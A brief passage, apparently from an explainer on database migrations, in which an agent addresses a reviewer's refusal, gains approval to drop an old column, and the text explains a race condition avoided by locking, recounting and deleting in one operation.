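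After the refusal, the agent copies the remaining numbers, updates the invoice service and asks again. Line 4 now shows zero, and the reviewer approves. But a customer could have saved a number in the old column after the program counted. The software can avoid losing that number by locking the table, repeating the count, and deleting the column only if the count is still zero, all as a single operation.
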